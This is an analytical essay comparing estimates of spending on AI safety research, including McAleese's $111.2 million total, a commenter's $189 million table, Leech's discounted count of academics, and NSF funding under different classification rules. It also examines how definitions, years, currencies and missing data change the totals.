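None of these estimates is a total for government spending in 2025 or 2026. NSF is the only government entry in the $111.2 million, so citing that figure as public money is a serious mistake.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese worked mainly from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds, and counted research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks. He left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation because he considers research on advanced AI more neglected and more important in the long run.

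Some funds support several causes, so he estimated the share that went to AI safety. For example, he judged that about two thirds of the $6.67 million the Long-Term Future Fund granted in 2023 concerned AI. Funds also give money to one another. Open Philanthropy supplies about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so he subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total in his chart of yearly funding.

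McAleese counted each grant in the year the funder made it, even if it lasted much longer. Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and he counted the whole sum in 2021. Spread evenly, it would add $2.2 million a year. Donations that the recipient saves are an even bigger problem. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. McAleese's chart leaves out this donation, which was about six times his total for 2024.

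His figures for 2024 include one government program, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at $10 million. Subtracting an even share of Open Philanthropy's contribution to the program leaves about $7.5 million in public money, less than 7 percent of the $111.2 million. If Open Philanthropy's total for any year includes its grant to NSF, he has counted that money twice in his series.

The NSF entry also doesn't fit his definition well. He read the program's call as covering robustness, the detection of unusual inputs, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment", and counted all of it. Strictly applied, his definition would cover only the few projects on generative AI, which account for a small part of the $10 million.

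McAleese estimated two other sources separately and left both out of the final table. For company safety teams, he used a simple formula:

Annual cost = number of safety staff × typical salary × 2

The formula multiplies wages by 2 to allow for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. This multiplier is based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London startup, the formula gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Using 1.6 or 3.3 instead would have changed the central figure to about $26 million or $53 million. The staff numbers were also guesses, such as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic, and they come from the 2023 version of the post.

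His estimate for universities ranged from $220,000, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million, counting others as well. He settled on $1 million a year, excluding NSF's program, partly because he believed private funds paid for most of the academic groups he had in mind.

The post discusses British government funding but doesn't count it in the 2024 total. The post describes the £100 million that ministers announced for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, and £117 million from UKRI for doctoral training centres in AI. It doesn't mention DARPA or ARIA. The total can therefore show what a group of mostly private funders gave to a narrowly defined field, but not whether governments neglect it.

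### From $111.2 million to $189 million

Before the final 2024 data were available, a reader posted a table in the comments with a total of $169 million for that year. Someone else added up the entries again and corrected the total to $189 million.

| Entry | Reader | McAleese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | 30 | Not included | +30 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 | +25 |
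| UK taskforce | 20 | Not included | +20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 | +16.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 | +6.8 |
| NSF | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | Not included | 9.9 | −9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund, from an industry group | Not included | 3 | −3 |
| Smaller donors | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
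| Total | 189 | 111.2 | +77.8 |

A little over half of the gap, $41.2 million, comes from different amounts for the same funders. The reader projected Open Philanthropy's giving from earlier years, but it gave less than projected. For the Future of Life Institute, the reader assumed the cryptocurrency would fetch $300 million and the institute would spend it evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year. McAleese instead counted the grant programs the institute announced in 2024, and called that figure uncertain as well. Another commenter had already doubted the institute would spend close to $30 million.

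The remaining $36.6 million arises because the two estimates include different funders. Company teams and the UK taskforce add $50 million to the reader's total. This is partly offset by $13 million that only McAleese's total includes, most of it from OpenAI's grants and the AI Safety Fund.

The two government entries account for only $15 million of the gap, but they are among the least certain. The reader noted that it was unclear how many years the taskforce's £100 million would cover. At the exchange rate McAleese used elsewhere in the post, £100 million is about $127 million, so an entry of $20 million implies spending it over a little more than six years. If the taskforce spent it over two years, the entry would be about $63 million and the reader's total about $232 million. Some of the money was also for work other than research, since McAleese describes the taskforce's job as communication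 about AI risk, international coordination and regulation.

The table doesn't explain the reader's $5 million figure for NSF, but subtracting Open Philanthropy's entire $5 million contribution from one year of the program's funding would produce it.

### Counting academics at a discount

Leech thought counts like the one from 2017 missed a great deal, because academics who have never heard of alignment may still do research that helps with it. He estimated that contribution in people, not money.

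He began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find how much of their work matters for controlling very advanced AI, he defined four fractions. C is the share of AI work that aims at capability, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. CS is the share of capability work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. The relevant share, SR, is:

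SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capability work that also improves safety, such as making a model less easily confused by noise. The second covers safety research on present-day systems that carries over to more advanced ones. Leech multiplied the share by the number of academics and then discounted the result by 80 percent, so five units of this work count as one unit of research aimed directly at the problem.

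He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of effective altruism, in which he included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not in his particular estimates, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs. The count excludes industry and non-technical research. It also excludes the best-known university safety groups, which he had assigned to effective altruism.

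To illustrate the model with invented fractions, suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80 percent, and S, CS and SL are 10 percent each. The relevant share is 0.8 percent plus 1.0 percent, or 1.8 percent, equivalent to 1,620 people before the discount.

| Discount | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,620 |
| 50% | 810 |
| 80% | 324 |
| 90% | 162 |
| 95% | 81 |
| 98% | 32 |

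Leech cites a review of AI safety work in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. With these fractions, academia contributes more than that group unless the discount exceeds about 93 percent. But the result depends just as much on SL, which appears in both terms, and the uncertainty about how many academics work on AI matters little by comparison. If only 1 percent of short-term safety work carries over, every number in the table falls by 90 percent, so 324 becomes 32.

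One commenter on Leech's post raised serious objections to the discount, arguing that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to solve other problems will rarely help with its hardest parts. The commenter guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. In the example, that would make all 1,620 academics together worth about 47 dedicated researchers, which requires a 97 percent discount. The commenter also pointed out that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and had judged two pieces of work from the dedicated group in 2019 to be more significant.

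Another commenter was unsure whether ignorance of the long-term risk would reduce the value of someone's research by 10 percent or 98 percent. If nobody can narrow that range, the model can support almost any conclusion about academia's importance. The commenter concluded from this uncertainty that persuading academics to work on the problem for its own sake could bring huge gains.

Some objections concern the comparison instead of the number. One reader noted that universities employ many people who study animals, yet it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. A reader who recommended looking at "differential" progress argued that most mainstream AI research helps capability at least as much as safety, so it shouldn't count in safety's favour. In the other direction, someone who was introducing AI models into hospital radiology clinics thought Leech had missed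 a lot of commercial work on reliability, which companies need before they can sell anything.

Leech later said of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair given his purpose, which was to show that the field is less neglected than the small totals suggest. His method is less suited to tallying government spending, because the discount reflects how useful the work is, not how much it costs. If a government pays the equivalent of 1,620 academics $100,000 each, it spends $162 million on the relevant work, however little the work helps. Applying the 80 percent discount would reduce the reported total to $32 million. An analyst could reasonably use the relevance fractions to apportion grants if evidence supported them, but should leave the discount out of the spending total.

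### One funder under five rules

The effect of the classification rule is easiest to see for a single funder. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that NSF spends nearly $800 million a year on AI research. Combining that amount with the shares from the federation's hand count of awards, and with the two program totals, gives five estimates of NSF's spending on AI safety research.

| What counts as AI safety research | Calculation | Annual amount |
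|---|---|---|
| NSF's dedicated safety program, without private money | $10 million − $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Programs named for some aspect of trustworthy AI | Total of the programs | $20 million |
| Awards mainly about robustness or safety | 6% of $800 million | $48 million |
| Awards mainly about any aspect of trustworthy AI | 10–15% of $800 million | $80–120 million |
| Awards with trustworthy AI as any of their aims | 18% of $800 million | $144 million |

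The largest answer is about 19 times the smallest. These answers are only illustrative, because the percentages come from one NSF directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, while the safety program's funding is from 2023 and 2024. AI awards from NSF's other directorates may contain a different share of safety work.

Three choices produce the factor of 19. Counting all the named programs instead of only the safety program multiplies the total by about 2.7, mostly because the definition changes. Counting relevant awards wherever they appear, instead of only those in the named programs, multiplies the total by five, from $20 million to about $100 million, without changing what counts as trustworthy AI. The $100 million is the middle of the range for awards whose primary aim is trustworthiness. Including awards for which trustworthiness is a lesser aim then adds 44 percent. The method of finding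 awards makes the largest difference in this example, although people usually argue about the definition.

A critic could cite the first row to say that NSF spends less than 1 percent of its AI budget on safety, while NSF could cite the last to claim 18 percent. Of the five rows, the fourth is the most defensible broad total, because it covers awards under any program name and leaves out those in which safety is only a minor topic. None is a good narrow total, because even the first includes projects on robots and power grids.

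The same choices would affect estimates for other agencies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. NSF's $800 million, from the earlier years, is about a quarter of that. Nobody has published a share comparable to NSF's 10 to 15 percent for the rest, and applying NSF's share to the full $3.3 billion would be a mistake because a health agency's AI projects are probably quite unlike those of a computer science directorate.

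### Differences that have nothing to do with definition

Estimates can differ because they cover different years, so an analyst should check the years before attributing a gap to definitions. In McAleese's data, which has much the same scope for both years, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants rose from about $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. Much of the twelvefold difference between the 2017 estimate and McAleese's 2024 total is probably also real growth, since both used narrow definitions.

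Estimates can also cover different subjects, which may not be clear from a short quotation. In 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote that the world devoted less than $50 million a year to AI safety or to work on the worst biological risks. That figure is a ceiling for two subjects, so it is not directly comparable with the organization's estimate of $40 million for AI safety alone that year, although the two look consistent.

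Confusing currencies causes smaller errors that are easy to miss. EA Crux Project lists the UK institute at $100 million from 2023 onwards. The British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, so the entry probably has the right number but the wrong currency symbol. Correcting it would add about $27 million, more than the annual budget of any NSF safety program. Its table of government programs also includes more than €100 million for implementing the EU's AI Act, most of which a tally of research would exclude under any definition of safety.

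Missing data are harder to correct because analysts can deal with them in opposite ways. Companies don't publish accounts of spending on their internal teams. EA Crux Project marks this spending as unknown, McAleese estimated it and then left it out, and the reader in the comments put in $30 million. A total that treats the missing amount as zero will look more precise than one that includes a guess, but will be further from the truth.

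Correcting for these differences narrows the gap between McAleese's total and the highest estimate but doesn't close it. Adding his $32 million for company teams to the $111.2 million gives about $143 million. The government programs that EA Crux Project lists are worth at least $260 million in total, counting a euro as a dollar. If that money were spread over five years, which is only an assumption, it would add $52 million a year and bring the total to about $195 million, still $55 million below the bottom of the page's range. The range may include funders that McAleese didn't count, or larger allowances for companies and universities.

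### The $10 million government total

One figure for government spending is much lower than any of this suggests. EA Crux Project contrasts the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building artificial general intelligence with about $10 million of public sector safety research. It also expresses this contrast as a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between capability and safety investment, which it credits to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Since $100 billion divided by $10 million is 10,000, the two claims are very likely the same claim. EA Crux Project gives no source for the ratio beyond Russell's name and doesn't list the programs that make up the $10 million.

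The $10 million estimate can't be right as a worldwide figure for recent years. Even spread over five years, ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI would come to about $15 million a year from one program in one country. The table of government programs on the same web page as the estimate also lists far more than $10 million in funding, although it mixes research with regulation and gives no end dates.

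The figure is more plausible as a narrow count for the United States in 2023 or 2024. NSF's safety program cost $10 million a year, including private money, and the page also lists $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. Either could be the source, but this is a guess. If one of them is, somebody reported a single US budget item as the total for the whole public sector.

The 10,000 to 1 ratio is also flawed because it compares all company spending on capability with only government spending on safety, leaving out safety research that companies and foundations pay for. With the page's own estimate of $250 million to $400 million for all safety research, the ratio would be between 250 and 400 to 1. Someone arguing that safety is badly underfunded could make the case just as well with that ratio and defend it more easily.

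### What a proposal's wording would admit

Proposals for much larger programs raise the same questions. New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, recommends that the federal government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "safety-critical neuro-symbolic research & development". Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses.

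If Congress provided the money in equal annual parts, it would come to $300 million a year, about 2.7 times McAleese's total for 2024. How much of it would be AI safety research depends on the term "safety-critical", which describes where people would use the systems, such as in a hospital or an aircraft, and doesn't limit the research to preventing harm. For example, a team could qualify by building a new kind of model that calculates drug doses more accurately. Under the broad definition, that project might count because fewer errors would reach patients, but it could equally be capability research. An analyst using the narrow definition would count little of the program, because the term doesn't refer to loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

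If applicants copied the program's name into their abstracts, a search for "safety" would return every award. The New Lines Institute also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up working groups on a research agenda for evaluation metrics. Of this work, only inventing the metrics would clearly count as research.

Wording also affects the economic case for such programs. *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (Society Speaks, 2026), posted on a civic discussion site in March 2026, is about an analysis of a major national investment in the trustworthiness, safety and security of AI. The analysis appears to be by RAND, a US research organisation. It uses break-even analysis to estimate how large a program's benefits would have to be to cover its cost, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

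Each of the three nouns can add benefits to that calculation that the others might not. A hypothetical program might cost $1 billion and aim partly to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If preventing the disaster is its only benefit, the program breaks even by making the disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. If it also covers trustworthiness, and saves $600 million by reducing ordinary errors and security failures, it needs to lower the chance of disaster by only 0.04 points. The wider program is easier to justify, but 60% of the benefit it needs to break even comes from work outside the narrow definition. An advocate who wins the money using the wider definition and then reports all $1 billion as spending on catastrophic risk has changed definitions.
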